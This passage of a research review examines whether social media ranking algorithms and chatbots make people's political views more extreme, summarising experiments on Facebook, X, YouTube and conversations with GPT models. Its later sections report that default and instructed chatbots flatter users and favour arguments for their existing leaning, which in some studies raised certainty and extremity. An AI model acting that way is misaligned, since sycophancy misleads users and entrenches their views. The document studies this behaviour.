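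People saw far more posts from the new outlets when the outlets matched their politics. To find out why, Levy treated the number of these posts as the product of three things: how many of the outlets a person subscribed to, each outlet's share of the feed, and how many posts the person saw in total. In a presentation also called *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, Levy (2024) reports that people offered opposing outlets subscribed to an average of 1.54, each outlet supplied 0.97% of their feed, and they saw 2,043 posts in total, which works out to 30.3 from the new outlets. People offered matching outlets subscribed to an average of 2.04, each outlet supplied 1.43% of their feed, and they saw 2,292 posts in total, or 66.7 from the new outlets.

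The algorithm was the largest single cause of the gap. If it had given opposing outlets as large a share of the feed as matching ones, people would have seen about 14 more posts from opposing outlets, which is 40% of the gap. Subscribing to as many opposing outlets as matching ones would have added 10 posts (27%), and spending equal time on Facebook would have added about 4 (10%). The rest of the gap exists because the three differences multiply one another.

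Facebook's algorithm isn't necessarily the main reason that people's feeds were one-sided. It learns partly from what users click on, so some of the 40% attributed to it reflects their own behaviour. Among people who got no offer, the feed was about as one-sided as the news they chose for themselves. Opposing outlets supplied 17% of the partisan news in their feeds and 19% of the partisan news they read elsewhere online. Levy suggests that people who seek out an opposing outlet without being prompted are unusually interested in it, so the algorithm is less likely to hide its posts from them.

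In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023), Hosseinmardi and colleagues used automated accounts (bots) to separate the effect of YouTube's recommendations from the effect of users' own choices. Several bots first watched the same sequence of videos from a real person's history, so YouTube had the same information about each bot. One bot then kept copying the real person, while the others picked from the recommendations by a fixed rule. On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan material than the real people had. The difference was largest for people who watched a lot of partisan videos.

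In *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer* (2022), Haroon and colleagues had earlier used fake accounts with partisan viewing histories and found biased recommendations on YouTube. This line of work also found that videos grew more extreme as the accounts followed more recommendations, an effect Liu and colleagues describe as significant but slight. The two sets of findings are compatible because recommendations can lean toward a user's side, but less strongly than the videos the user would choose freely. These audits can't measure how the videos affect people, since bots have no opinions to change.

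### News from the other side

Levy surveyed people again about two months after the offer, and 17,635 answered. Twenty questions covered political issues and figures in the news at the time, such as gun control and the Mueller investigation into Russian interference. The gap in opinions between people offered liberal outlets and people offered conservative ones was only 0.005 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

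Levy's index measures how conservative someone's answers are, not how far they are from the midpoint, but it should still have detected a rise in extremity. If matching news had made people more extreme, liberals offered liberal outlets would have ended up to the left of liberals offered conservative ones, and conservatives offered conservative outlets would have ended up to the right of conservatives offered liberal ones. This comparison could have missed the effect if opposing news had also made people more extreme, but Levy looked for such a backlash and found none.

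Dislike of the other party did change. Levy combined five questions into an index of affective polarization. The index was 0.03 standard deviations lower among people offered opposing outlets than among people offered matching ones, or 0.06 lower in Levy's estimate for those who subscribed. One question asked people to rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100. Opposing outlets narrowed the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other one by 0.58 degrees, or 0.96 for subscribers. The same gap grew by 4 to 11 degrees in the US from 1996 to 2016, depending on which surveys we count.

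As with chatbots, the result depends on the comparison group. People offered matching outlets were about as hostile as people offered nothing (a difference of 0.005 standard deviations), so extra agreement doesn't seem to have increased hostility. Offering people opposing outlets made them slightly less hostile than offering them nothing (by 0.028 standard deviations). These comparisons are less reliable than the main one because people who got no offer were more likely to answer the second survey.

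The lopsided result has a simple explanation. People who got no offer saw about 23 posts from matching outlets in two weeks and fewer than 3 from opposing ones. The offers increased posts from matching outlets almost fourfold and posts from opposing outlets twelvefold. If people become more extreme because they hear new arguments, as Burnstein and Vinokur thought, then a feed that adds to the many familiar arguments they already see shouldn't change their views much.

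Three of Levy's questions concerned openness to the other side, and the results were mixed. People offered opposing outlets said they found it slightly less difficult to see things from the other party's point of view (0.041 standard deviations). They were not detectably more likely to think it important to consider that party's perspective, or to say that it had good ideas. These are self-reports, and Levy didn't test whether people could state the other side's case.

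Levy's explanation is that people learned the other side's reasons without finding them important. Suppose that in judging a carbon tax, Democrats give 90% of the weight to emissions and 10% to electricity prices, while Republicans do the reverse. A Democrat who scores the tax +10 on emissions and 0 on prices rates it +9 overall. Using the same scores, this person would expect someone with Republican priorities to rate it +1, so Republicans who rate it −8 seem unreasonable.

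The Democrat then reads in *The Wall Street Journal* that the tax would raise prices, and lowers that score to −5. Their own opinion barely moves, from +9 to +8.5. But they now expect someone with Republican priorities to rate the tax at −3.5, so the part of the Republican position that they can't explain shrinks from 9 points to 4.5. This fits the finding that opposing news improved people's attitudes toward the other party without changing their attitudes toward their own. It fits less well with the finding that people did no better on questions about recent news.

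Opposing views sometimes have a stronger effect. In 2018, Bail and colleagues paid Twitter users to follow bots that shared messages from the other side, and found that this could make people more polarized. Levy points out that the bots shared messages from opinion leaders, who may irritate people more than a newspaper does, and that payment kept people reading who would otherwise have stopped. In Levy's own experiment, people who strongly disliked Fox News could decline it.

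Levy also roughly estimated how much Facebook contributes to the hostility. A feed with equal amounts of matching and opposing news would narrow the thermometer gap by about 3.9 degrees. A feed as one-sided as people's other online news would narrow it by only about 0.2 degrees. These figures come from around a thousand people and are very imprecise. If they are roughly right, most of the imbalance that contributes to the gap comes from people's general news habits.

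### Taking agreement away

During the 2020 US presidential election, Meta let outside academics run experiments on Facebook and Instagram. In *Like-Minded Sources on Facebook Are Prevalent but Not Polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) first looked at the feeds of all active adult users in the US. Most of what these users saw came from sources that shared their politics, though little of it was political information or news. The researchers then ran an experiment on 23,377 people, cutting content from like-minded sources by about a third for one group.

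The researchers looked at eight kinds of attitude, and none measurably changed. One was ideological extremity, so this experiment addresses the question more directly than the others. The effect on another, affective polarization, was smaller than 0.03 standard deviations.

In a companion experiment, Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones, which show the newest posts first. This changed the political content people saw and made them use the platforms less, but it had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or polarization.

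Critics have given several reasons to be cautious about these null results. Bagchi and colleagues objected in 2024 that Facebook had made emergency changes to its algorithm around the election, which reduced the amount of untrustworthy news in ordinary feeds. Guess and colleagues may therefore have compared chronological feeds with ranked feeds that were more trustworthy than usual. This seriously weakens their result as evidence that Facebook's normal algorithm doesn't make people more extreme. The objection matters less for Nyhan and colleagues, because both of their groups had ranked feeds and presumably got the same changes. But like-minded posts may also have been less inflammatory than usual that autumn.

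A second objection is that the treatments were weak. If only a small part of a feed is political, cutting like-minded content by a third makes only a small change to the political content someone sees, and the treatments didn't change what people got from television, friends and other websites. Most people answered the surveys after an average of only about six weeks of treatment, in the middle of a presidential campaign.

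The users had also spent years with ranked feeds before the study. If ranking made someone more extreme in 2014, three months with a different feed in 2020 might not undo it.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, designed an experiment that could address this. In 2023, X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. About a quarter of the 4,965 people in the study had been using the chronological feed. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one feed or the other for about seven weeks, so they could test the effects of turning the algorithm on as well as turning it off.

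Turning off the ranked feed changed no political attitudes, just as on Facebook. Switching to it from the chronological feed moved people to the right by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. For example, 25% of people who switched to the ranked feed considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Affective polarization didn't change in either case.

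Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain the difference. People who turned the algorithm on started following more conservative activists. Anyone who later turns it off still follows the accounts they found through it, so their feed never fully returns to what it was. If this is right, experiments that only switch an algorithm off will underestimate the effect it had already had.

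Differences between users could also explain the result. The people who turned the algorithm on had earlier chosen to avoid it, and they may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The group was also fairly small, at 1,206 people. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other background traits, which made little difference, but they acknowledge that personality could still play a part.

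The result is also weaker evidence about agreement than it first appears, because X's algorithm didn't simply match people's views. It showed Democrats more of the other side, raising the conservative share of the political posts they saw from 5.4% to 9.3%. Democrats' opinions hardly changed, and most of the shift came from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably. The researchers measured the direction of people's opinions, not their distance from the midpoint. A Republican who moves right has probably become more extreme, but an independent may just have been persuaded.

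### Slanted recommendations on YouTube

Liu and colleagues avoided the problem of shifting algorithms by building their own video site. It looked like YouTube and drew on YouTube's recommendations, but the researchers controlled which ones appeared. They ran four experiments on gun control and the minimum wage, with 8,883 people in total.

In the first three experiments, people answered questions about their views and came back a week later to watch videos. After an opening video, they picked each next one from four recommendations, for up to five videos in all. For some people, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched, while for the others the four were evenly split. In the last experiment, the researchers tested the rabbit hole idea by assigning people a sequence of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme.

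The slanted recommendations changed what people watched and how long they stayed. They had no substantial effect on policy attitudes, affective polarization or trust in the media. The opening video did affect people with moderate views, so the videos could persuade some viewers.

Each session lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, so the study can't rule out effects that build up over years. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, and that they may have missed effects on small groups of vulnerable people. YouTube's recommendations may also have been more harmful before the company changed them in 2019, they say, but they made their own recommendations more slanted than YouTube's current ones and still saw little change. They conclude that recommendations may polarize people in some cases but don't do so everywhere.

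The contrast between the two groups was smaller than it may sound. Even the balanced menu offered two videos from each side, so someone who wanted to watch only videos in favour of gun control could usually find one in either condition. This is realistic, because YouTube users also choose their videos, but it means that the study tests the effect of a more slanted menu, and people's choices can cancel out part of the difference. An agreeing chatbot leaves less room for this, because the user can't pick a different reply from a list.

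### Hostility instead of agreement

The experiments that most clearly reduced polarization didn't try to change how often people saw views they agreed with. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a language model to find posts on X that expressed hostility toward the other party or contempt for democratic norms. For ten days, they showed 1,256 consenting users either more or fewer of these posts. According to Stray and colleagues, the effect on affective polarization was equivalent to 2.1 degrees on the feeling thermometer. Seeing more of these posts also made people sadder and angrier straight away.

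This is more than twice the effect that Levy found among people who subscribed to opposing outlets, and it took ten days instead of two months. The experiments differ too much for an exact comparison, but seeing angry posts in a feed may do more to make people dislike their opponents than seeing posts they agree with.

Stray and colleagues ran a larger and longer test around the 2024 US election. They gave 9,386 people a browser extension that could change their feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months. Some people kept their normal feeds, and the others got one of five alternatives. One alternative added news from reliable outlets across the political spectrum, and another favoured constructive posts and ranked insults and outrage lower.

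On average, the five alternatives reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the thermometer gap by 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues compare this to reversing about two and a half years of the long-term rise in US polarization. Only two alternatives had a statistically significant effect individually. Adding news lowered polarization by 0.044 standard deviations, and favouring constructive posts while demoting toxic ones lowered it by 0.042. Favouring constructive posts without demoting toxic ones had no significant effect, though the difference between the two versions could be due to chance.

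The other two alternatives were closer to the idea of bursting a filter bubble. One replaced political posts with posts that should appeal to both Republicans and Democrats, and the other used posts that contradicted stereotypes about each party. Both estimates pointed toward less polarization, but neither was statistically significant.

The overall result doesn't clearly show that people became more open. They felt warmer toward the other party but cooler toward their own, and both changes narrow the gap between their feelings toward the two parties. The researchers found no significant effect on empathy for the other side. They tested ten main outcomes, and the result for polarization only just met the usual threshold for significance, so a replication would be useful. Changing the whole feed might have a larger effect, though, because the extension worked only on computers and most people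 use social media on their phones.

### What the experiments leave out

The experiments say much more about dislike of the other party than about the outcomes that matter most for the claim about agreement.

| Experiment | Positions on issues | Affective polarization | Understanding of the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy, Facebook subscriptions | No detectable effect | Slightly lower with opposing news than with matching news | Slightly less difficulty seeing the other party's point of view |
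| Nyhan and colleagues, fewer like-minded sources | No detectable effect, including on extremity | No detectable effect | Not reported |
| Guess and colleagues, chronological feeds | No detectable effect | No detectable effect | Not reported |
| Liu and colleagues, slanted video recommendations | No substantial effect | No substantial effect | Not reported |
| Gauthier and colleagues, X's algorithm | Moved right when people turned it on | No detectable effect | Not reported |
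| Piccardi and colleagues, hostile posts on X | Not reported | Changed with exposure to hostile posts | Not reported |
| Stray and colleagues, five alternative rankings | Not reported | Slightly lower | No detectable effect on empathy |

The table has no column for certainty because none of the experiments reports it as an outcome. Levy asked people how certain they were, but only at the start, to see whether people who were more certain responded differently. This is a large gap, because the models of agreement predict a rise in certainty above all. Someone who already favours gun control might become harder to persuade otherwise after seeing a hundred more posts in favour, but still give the same survey answer as before, so these experiments would have missed the change.

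These experiments could also miss a large effect on a few people. Levy's experiment was one of the biggest, and the smallest difference in affective polarization it could reliably detect was roughly 0.02 standard deviations. If one person in a hundred became more hostile by one standard deviation and nobody else changed, the average would rise by only 0.01 standard deviations.

Some evidence suggests that any effects are concentrated in this way. Liu and colleagues cite a study by Chen and colleagues in which few people watched extremist channels on YouTube, and those who did tended to be subscribers who already held hostile views. This suggests that most viewers of such channels go looking for them, although a recommendation may have played a part in how they first found them.

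Another limit is that these experiments recruited adults, whose average age was about 48 in Levy's experiment and about 50 in the one on X. People that age have usually had decades to form their political views. A feed might matter more to a 15-year-old who has never thought about immigration.

Finally, all of these experiments changed the feeds of a few thousand people while everyone else's stayed the same, so politicians and journalists kept writing for the old algorithm. If ranking by engagement rewards people for writing angrier posts, it could polarize a whole country, including people who rarely use social media. Comparing users with different feeds wouldn't detect that effect. Stray and colleagues therefore expect that changing the ranking for everyone would have a larger effect than their experiment did, but only the platforms can run that test.

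## What does a short conversation with an agreeing chatbot do to political views?

Social media users can scroll past posts they dislike, but a chatbot replies directly to what someone types, and researchers can control whether it agrees. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje and colleagues tested how an agreeing chatbot affects political views in three experiments with 3,285 people. They also measured certainty, which the experiments on social media feeds did not.

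After a short chat with an agreeing chatbot, people held slightly more extreme positions and felt more certain of them. A challenging chatbot had the opposite effects. A default chatbot didn't make people's positions significantly more extreme.

### Three experiments on political issues

In the first experiment, as Hedrih describes it, 1,083 Americans rated how far they agreed with gun control and how certain they were of their view. They then had a short chat with GPT-4o and gave both ratings again. Some people discussed gun control with a chatbot that agreed with them, a default one, or one that challenged them and tried to open them to other perspectives. A control group chatted about owning cats and dogs.

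The later experiments covered more issues and more models. In each one, the researchers kept the numbers of Democrats and Republicans roughly balanced.

| Experiment | People | Models | What people talked to |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,083 | GPT-4o | An agreeing, challenging or default chatbot about gun control, or a chatbot about pets |
| Second | 1,019 | GPT-5 | The same four options, with abortion, immigration or universal healthcare as the political issue |
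| Third | 1,183 | GPT-5, Claude and Gemini | An agreeing or challenging chatbot, with or without facts, or a chatbot about pets |

Iyer reports that the agreeing chatbot raised extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04, but doesn't say which experiment the figures come from. The challenging chatbot lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group, and also lowered certainty.

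These are small changes. On a scale from 0 to 100, a rise of 2.68 points would take someone from 70 to about 73. If the standard deviation were 15, that rise would be a Cohen's d of 0.18, just below the conventional threshold for a small effect.

It is safer to conclude that extremity and certainty both rose modestly than that certainty rose more. Certainty rose by more points, but the two measures may have different ranges. If extremity is the distance from the midpoint of a 100-point scale, it can't exceed 50, while certainty can reach 100. Extremity would then have risen by about 5% of its range and certainty by about 4%.

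If both extremity figures use the control group as their baseline, people who talked to the agreeing chatbot ended up about 5 points more extreme than people who talked to the challenging one. Nearly half of that gap came from the challenging chatbot making people less extreme.

The researchers had expected the default chatbot to raise extremity as well, but people who discussed gun control with it didn't become significantly more extreme. This helps to rule out the possibility that simply thinking about politics, which the chats about pets didn't involve, made attitudes more extreme.

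That doesn't prove that the default chatbot had no effect. With 1,083 people in four groups, each group had only about 270 if the split was even. If the agreeing chatbot raised extremity by 2.7 points and the default one by 1.5, the first effect could be statistically significant and the second not, though the difference between them might be due to chance. Conlon and Schwardmann tested default chatbots more directly, in an experiment on choices.

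Rathje and colleagues also asked people how they compared with the average person on desirable traits such as intelligence and empathy. Agreeing chatbots inflated these self-ratings. This is better evidence of overconfidence than the rise in political certainty. Random assignment should make the groups about equally intelligent, and a short chat about politics won't have changed that, so a difference in self-ratings reflects how people see themselves rather than how intelligent they are. A later attempt to find the same inflation failed, as the section on longer conversations explains.

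### Facts and flattery

An agreeing chatbot usually praises the user's view and gives reasons for it. Rathje and colleagues varied the two separately in their third experiment to find out which matters more. Some agreeing chatbots supported the user's view with facts, while others only validated it. Some challenging chatbots gave facts against the user's view, while others disagreed without giving any.

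When the chatbots gave facts, people who talked to an agreeing one ended up with more extreme views than people who talked to a challenging one. Iyer reports no such difference when the chatbots gave no facts. Rathje and colleagues conclude that one-sided facts explain the effects on extremity and certainty, while validation explains why people enjoyed the agreeing chatbot more.

This is what Burnstein and Vinokur's account of group polarization predicts. It also fits the number puzzle, in which the choice of examples seemed to matter more than enthusiastic praise.

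This result fits less well with older research on corroboration, in which people's ratings became more extreme after someone simply agreed with them. The source of the agreement may explain the difference. If a dental patient finds the chair comfortable and another patient agrees, that agreement is evidence about the chair, because the other patient has sat in it too. A chatbot's agreement with a user's opinion on gun control is not evidence for that opinion if the chatbot would praise any opinion.

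The third experiment doesn't show whether supporting facts made people more extreme or opposing facts made them less so. Both probably happened, since the agreeing and challenging chatbots had effects of similar size in opposite directions compared with the control group. In Levy's Facebook experiment, by contrast, extra news from people's own side barely changed their hostility to the other party, while news from the other side reduced it slightly. The results may differ because Levy measured a different outcome, but a chatbot may also be better than a newspaper at finding supporting arguments the user hasn't heard.

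The finding of no difference between the chatbots without facts is also uncertain. If the researchers divided people evenly among five groups, each had fewer than 240 people, so they could have missed a small effect of validation.

If facts are the main cause, checking a chatbot's answers for errors won't solve the problem, because a chatbot can mislead people with true facts alone, as one did in Chandra and colleagues' simulations.

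The result is more encouraging for a chatbot that tells users their concern is reasonable and then gives them the best evidence on both sides. If people's enjoyment comes from the validation and their more extreme views come from the one-sided facts, such a chatbot could keep much of the appeal without making views more extreme. Rathje and colleagues didn't test this combination, though, and people might enjoy the validation less when an opposing argument follows it.

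### Praise from a balanced chatbot

Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, tested a chatbot that was complimentary but balanced. In the study, 224 Americans discussed self-driving cars with versions of GPT-4o for about six minutes on average. Every version opened with a neutral overview of benefits and concerns, then asked for the person's opinion. Some versions then took the person's side and gave only supporting arguments, while others kept presenting both sides. Within each of these groups, some versions also offered praise, such as "That's an excellent point!", and the rest stayed formal.

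People found the agreeing chatbot less authentic when it was complimentary than when it was formal, rating it 3.55 compared with 4.09 on a scale from 1 to 7. The balanced chatbot showed the opposite pattern, scoring 4.03 when complimentary and 3.71 when formal. Perceived authenticity predicted how much people trusted the chatbot.

People's comments help to explain this. Of those who talked to the complimentary agreeing chatbot, 26 expressed scepticism, and one compared it to a "yes man". By contrast, a man whose formal chatbot had agreed with him didn't think its programming was the reason. He wrote, "I think I was making good points about the future of driverless cars".

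This matters for the models in which users protect themselves by discounting flattery. Obvious praise may warn people that a chatbot is trying to please them, so a company that removed the compliments but still let its chatbot give only arguments that support the user's view might make it more misleading.

People who talked to the balanced chatbots felt more irritated and looked harder for flaws in the answers than people whose chatbots took their side. Praise made no significant difference to this reaction, but some people who talked to the balanced chatbot that praised them said they liked having their view acknowledged and then hearing others.

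Sun and Wang also asked people to rate self-driving cars before and after the chat, on 7-point scales such as harmful to beneficial. The average rating didn't change significantly (p = 0.40), and most people moved by no more than a point.

Extremity could have risen without changing the average, so this result may not contradict the findings of Rathje and colleagues. Sun and Wang chose self-driving cars because opinion was evenly divided (in a pretest, 45% of people were positive and 40% were negative). If people on both sides became more extreme, their shifts would largely cancel out in the average. The test also combined the agreeing and balanced chatbots, which should have different effects.

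In an exploratory analysis that comes closer to measuring extremity, Sun and Wang counted how many people who started with a positive or negative view held it at least as strongly afterwards.

| Chatbot | Held their view at least as strongly |
|---|---|
| Agreeing and formal | 72.9% |
| Agreeing and complimentary | 67.9% |
| Balanced and complimentary | 60.4% |
| Balanced and formal | 57.1% |

The pattern is in the same direction as the results of Rathje and colleagues, but it is weak evidence. Even if agreement had no effect, a gap this large between the agreeing and balanced chatbots would appear in roughly 5% to 10% of experiments of this size. The percentages also include people who didn't change at all, so the agreeing chatbots may only have kept people's views the same, while the balanced ones persuaded some to moderate theirs.

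Sun and Wang list an average change of 0.45 points for each balanced chatbot, compared with 0.34 and 0.40 for the agreeing ones. This adds to the doubt, because we would expect larger changes with the agreeing chatbots if agreement strongly reinforced people's views.

People who started at 1 or 7 mostly stayed there or moved only slightly. Sun and Wang interpret this as a sign that extreme views are firmly anchored, but it is partly a result of the scale, because someone who already answers 7 can't give a more favourable answer.

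The same problem affects Rathje and colleagues' figures, where the average may understate the effect of agreement. If 30% of people started at one end of the scale and couldn't become more extreme, an average rise of 2.68 points would mean an average rise of about 3.8 points among everyone else.

### Would it happen outside an experiment?

Rathje and colleagues asked people for their views just before and just after the chat. Someone who has just read several arguments for stricter gun laws may give a stronger answer than they would a week later, when they have forgotten some of those arguments and perhaps heard a few from the other side. A rise of 2.68 points straight after a chat could therefore last or fade.

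People may also have guessed the experiment's purpose. Someone who gives their opinion on gun control, hears a chatbot praise it, and then sees the same question again can probably work out what result the researchers are looking for, and some people will try to help. The third experiment is some evidence against this explanation. Praise without facts makes the purpose at least as obvious, yet people whose chatbot offered it didn't end up more extreme than people whose chatbot disagreed without facts. Guessing could still explain part of the effect if people think that facts, but not flattery, should change their answers.

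Another difficulty is that few real users tell a chatbot to affirm everything they believe. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, used conversations Rathje had supplied, in which chatbots had similar instructions to agree and flatter or to challenge. The topics were moral and personal, not political. Earlier testing had found that the two kinds of chatbot differed greatly in how much they seemed to agree, validate and flatter, so they are closer to opposite extremes than to two products someone might choose between.

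How much the agreeing chatbot differs from an ordinary one probably depends on the topic. Rehani and colleagues also had people read conversations about stress with chatbots, some of which were told to be empathetic. None were told to flatter users, but they still rarely disagreed with them. So an ordinary chatbot may behave more like an agreeing one when someone describes a bad week at work than when they argue for gun control.

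Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) at the UK government's AI Security Institute compared agreeing and default versions of GPT-4o in *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*. They asked people in the UK to research two of four topics: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. The agreeing version, tested with 488 people, had instructions to support whatever the user already believed. Another version argued for a randomly chosen side.

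Before and after their research, people rated how much they agreed with true and false statements about all four topics. In an earlier trial with standard chatbots, research had made people better at telling true statements from false ones, with an estimated effect of 0.26. The special instructions changed this effect by 0.03, with a plausible range from −0.06 to 0.12. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that the agreeing and persuasive chatbots didn't change people's views any more than the default one did.

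The range still allows for a small effect, since the researchers in the earlier trial treated only differences within 0.05 of zero as negligible. But it suggests that agreement influenced people's factual beliefs much less than doing the research did.

The conclusion about people's views is harder to apply to extremity. Luettgau and colleagues measured what they called extremism by counting people whose answers crossed the midpoint of the scale. This left out anyone who became more extreme by moving from 5 to 7 out of 7, but included people who moved only from mild disagreement at 3 to mild agreement at 4. The researchers also measured agreement with progressive and conservative statements, but averaged over people on both sides, so opposite shifts could cancel out.

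Both sets of results can therefore be right. An agreeing chatbot that picks facts in favour of gun control could give someone more reasons to support it strongly without making them worse at telling true statements from false ones.

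## Do ordinary chatbots push people further the way they already lean?

Across 30 decisions, Conlon and Schwardmann compared people who talked to a default chatbot with people who decided alone. People who leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together after a chat, even though the chatbot mostly took their side. They also became more certain of their choices.

Most of the decisions were about money, and hardly any were political. Recent research on politics provides more evidence about what chatbots tell people with different views than about whether those people change their minds.

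### Thirty decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann recruited 1,510 Americans online in March 2026 and gave each ten decisions, chosen at random from a set of 30. They took the set from an earlier economics study, so they couldn't pick decisions that suited a particular result. Some decisions were about investing money, forecasting a company's earnings or working out a tax bill, and others were about sharing money with strangers.

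One was the dictator game, a standard test of generosity. Each person has $3 and can send any part of it to a stranger. Whatever they send doubles but has a 10% chance of getting lost on the way. After reading the rules, people said whether they leaned toward "Send little or nothing" or "Send a substantial amount".

People then went straight to their final choice for about a third of their decisions, talked to a default chatbot first for another third, and talked to an agreeing chatbot first for the rest. The assignment was random. The two chatbots had the same instructions, except that the agreeing one also had to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it. Each chat opened with a pre-written message that described the decision and the person's leaning, and lasted between two and a half and four minutes. People had about 10,000 conversations, half with GPT-4o and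 half with GPT-5.2.

The researchers then compared the gap between the two camps' final choices with and without a chat. For example, choices in the dictator game would converge if the two camps sent an average of $2.00 and $1.00 without a chat but $1.90 and $1.10 after one. Because some decisions were in dollars and others in hours or percentages, the researchers divided each gap by the standard deviation of choices among people who didn't chat.

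### A sycophantic chatbot that brought people together

The default chatbot was clearly sycophantic. The researchers listed 201 considerations that might come up, such as boredom as a reason to take on less paid work, and had another language model record which ones the chatbot raised. On average, 62% of the considerations the chatbot raised favoured the user's leaning. The chatbot also agreed with people more than it disagreed, and flattered them more than it criticised them, in all 30 decisions. When human raters checked a sample of the conversations, the language model agreed with them about the considerations 79% of the time, slightly more often than the raters agreed with each other.

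Yet people's choices moved closer together. Without a chat, people who leaned toward the higher option and people who leaned toward the lower one ended up 1.03 standard deviations apart. After talking to the default chatbot, the first group chose 0.113 standard deviations lower than they otherwise would have, and the second group chose 0.103 higher. This narrowed the gap by about 0.22 standard deviations, or a fifth.

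The agreeing chatbot raised the share of supporting considerations to 77%, and almost all of the convergence disappeared. The gap was 0.03 standard deviations narrower than without a chat, a difference that was not statistically significant. The plausible range runs from 0.10 narrower to 0.04 wider, so the agreeing chatbot could have pushed people apart, but probably not by much.

The agreeing chatbot left people 0.18 standard deviations further apart than the default one did, but only because the default one had brought them together. Agreement therefore does push people apart, as critics fear, but something else in the conversations had an opposite effect at least as large.

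The estimate pointed toward convergence for 25 of the 30 decisions. Only one decision, how much to pay for two bags of coffee, had even borderline evidence of divergence. With 30 decisions, we would expect one or two results like that by chance.

The evidence for convergence is weaker for the eight decisions with a moral side. The default chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.07 standard deviations in these decisions, which could easily be due to chance, and by 0.16 in the others. The difference between those two figures could also be due to chance. With the agreeing chatbot, people who leaned toward the higher option in moral decisions, which often meant being more generous, moved 0.14 standard deviations further in that direction. People who leaned toward the lower option also moved up slightly, so the two groups didn't move significantly further apart.

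### What experts had predicted

Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and asked them to predict the results. Most (84.7%) correctly expected the default chatbot to be sycophantic. But 82.3% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would make choices diverge, and only 10.0% predicted at least as much convergence as the experiment found. Senior researchers were about as likely to predict divergence as junior ones.

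Nearly three quarters of the experts who predicted convergence expected it because they thought sycophancy would backfire, perhaps because obvious flattery would make people reconsider. If they were right, the agreeing chatbot should have produced more convergence than the default one, but it produced less. Only 2.4% of the experts predicted both that people would converge and that more sycophancy would weaken the effect.

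The order of the survey questions probably made the experts more mistaken. They answered a question about how sycophantic the chatbot would be before one about people's choices, which drew their attention to the one feature that pushes toward divergence.

The experts were also predicting a slightly different measure, on which the convergence was smaller. Three of the decisions had only two options, such as whether to cooperate with a stranger. If nearly everyone who leans toward cooperating does cooperate, a chat can hardly push that group further, but a few careless or hesitant answers will narrow the gap. For these decisions, the survey asked how certain people were that one option was right, rather than which option they chose. When the researchers analysed their data the same way, the estimate fell from about 0.21 to 0.13 standard deviations. The smaller figure is safer to use, though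 it is still clear evidence of convergence.

### More certain, but not further apart

After each decision, people also rated how certain they were about two things. The first was that the best choice was close to their own. Someone who sent $1.00 in the dictator game, for example, rated how certain they were that sending between $0.90 and $1.10 was best. The second was the general direction, such as whether the best amount was above or below $1.50.

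| Change compared with no chat, in standard deviations | Default chatbot | Agreeing chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the two camps' choices | −0.22 | −0.03 |
| Certainty about the choice, where there is a right answer | +0.16 | +0.17 |
| Certainty about the choice, where there isn't | +0.13 | +0.20 |
| Size of errors, where there is a right answer | −0.12 | −0.10 |
| Gap between the two camps' confidence about direction | −0.07 | +0.12 |

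Both chatbots made people more certain of their choices. With the default chatbot, this happened even as the two camps' choices moved closer together. Someone who had leaned toward sending a lot might send a little less than they would have alone, yet feel surer that the amount was right. Measuring only certainty would have made it look as if the default chatbot entrenched people's views.

After talking to the default chatbot, people made smaller errors on the seven decisions that had a correct answer, so their greater certainty wasn't necessarily overconfidence. The increase in certainty is harder to justify for the agreeing chatbot. It raised certainty by at least as much, but its effect on errors shrank to 0.04 standard deviations and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for differences between people and between decisions. On questions without a right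 answer, it made people significantly more certain than the default chatbot did.

The last row of the table shows the most worrying result. The agreeing chatbot barely changed the gap between the two camps' choices, but each camp became more confident that its own direction was right. Conlon and Schwardmann report this increase in confidence in an appendix and focus on choices in their conclusions. Choices probably matter more for decisions people make once, but confidence may matter more for opinions they will have to defend or reconsider later, because people who are surer of their side may be harder to persuade to leave it. The experiment didn't test whether the people who became more confident were harder to persuade.

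For the default chatbot, the equivalent gap in confidence shrank by 0.05 to 0.07 standard deviations, depending on the analysis, and only the larger decrease was statistically significant. So the chatbot made people more certain of their particular choice, but not that their original leaning was right.

### Why choices converged

One of the published conversations shows how a chatbot can be agreeable and still moderate someone's choice. A participant had to divide $1,000 between a savings account and a riskier stock fund, and leaned toward savings. The default chatbot replied that this made sense if losses would be stressful, then suggested putting a small part into the fund, perhaps 20%. The participant invested $200. We can't know what this person would have done alone, but someone who had planned to put everything into savings would have ended up closer to people who favored the fund,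 after a conversation that felt supportive.

Conlon and Schwardmann think choices converged mainly because the chatbot gave people information. If two people disagree partly because each has overlooked something, learning more should bring both closer to the best answer. The smaller errors on questions with a right answer fit this explanation. Choices also converged more in conversations where the chatbot stated more checkable facts or mentioned a number close to the correct answer.

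The share of supporting arguments predicted convergence better than the chatbot's overall level of agreement did, and flattery was the weakest predictor. This matches what Rathje and colleagues found about facts and validation in their political experiments.

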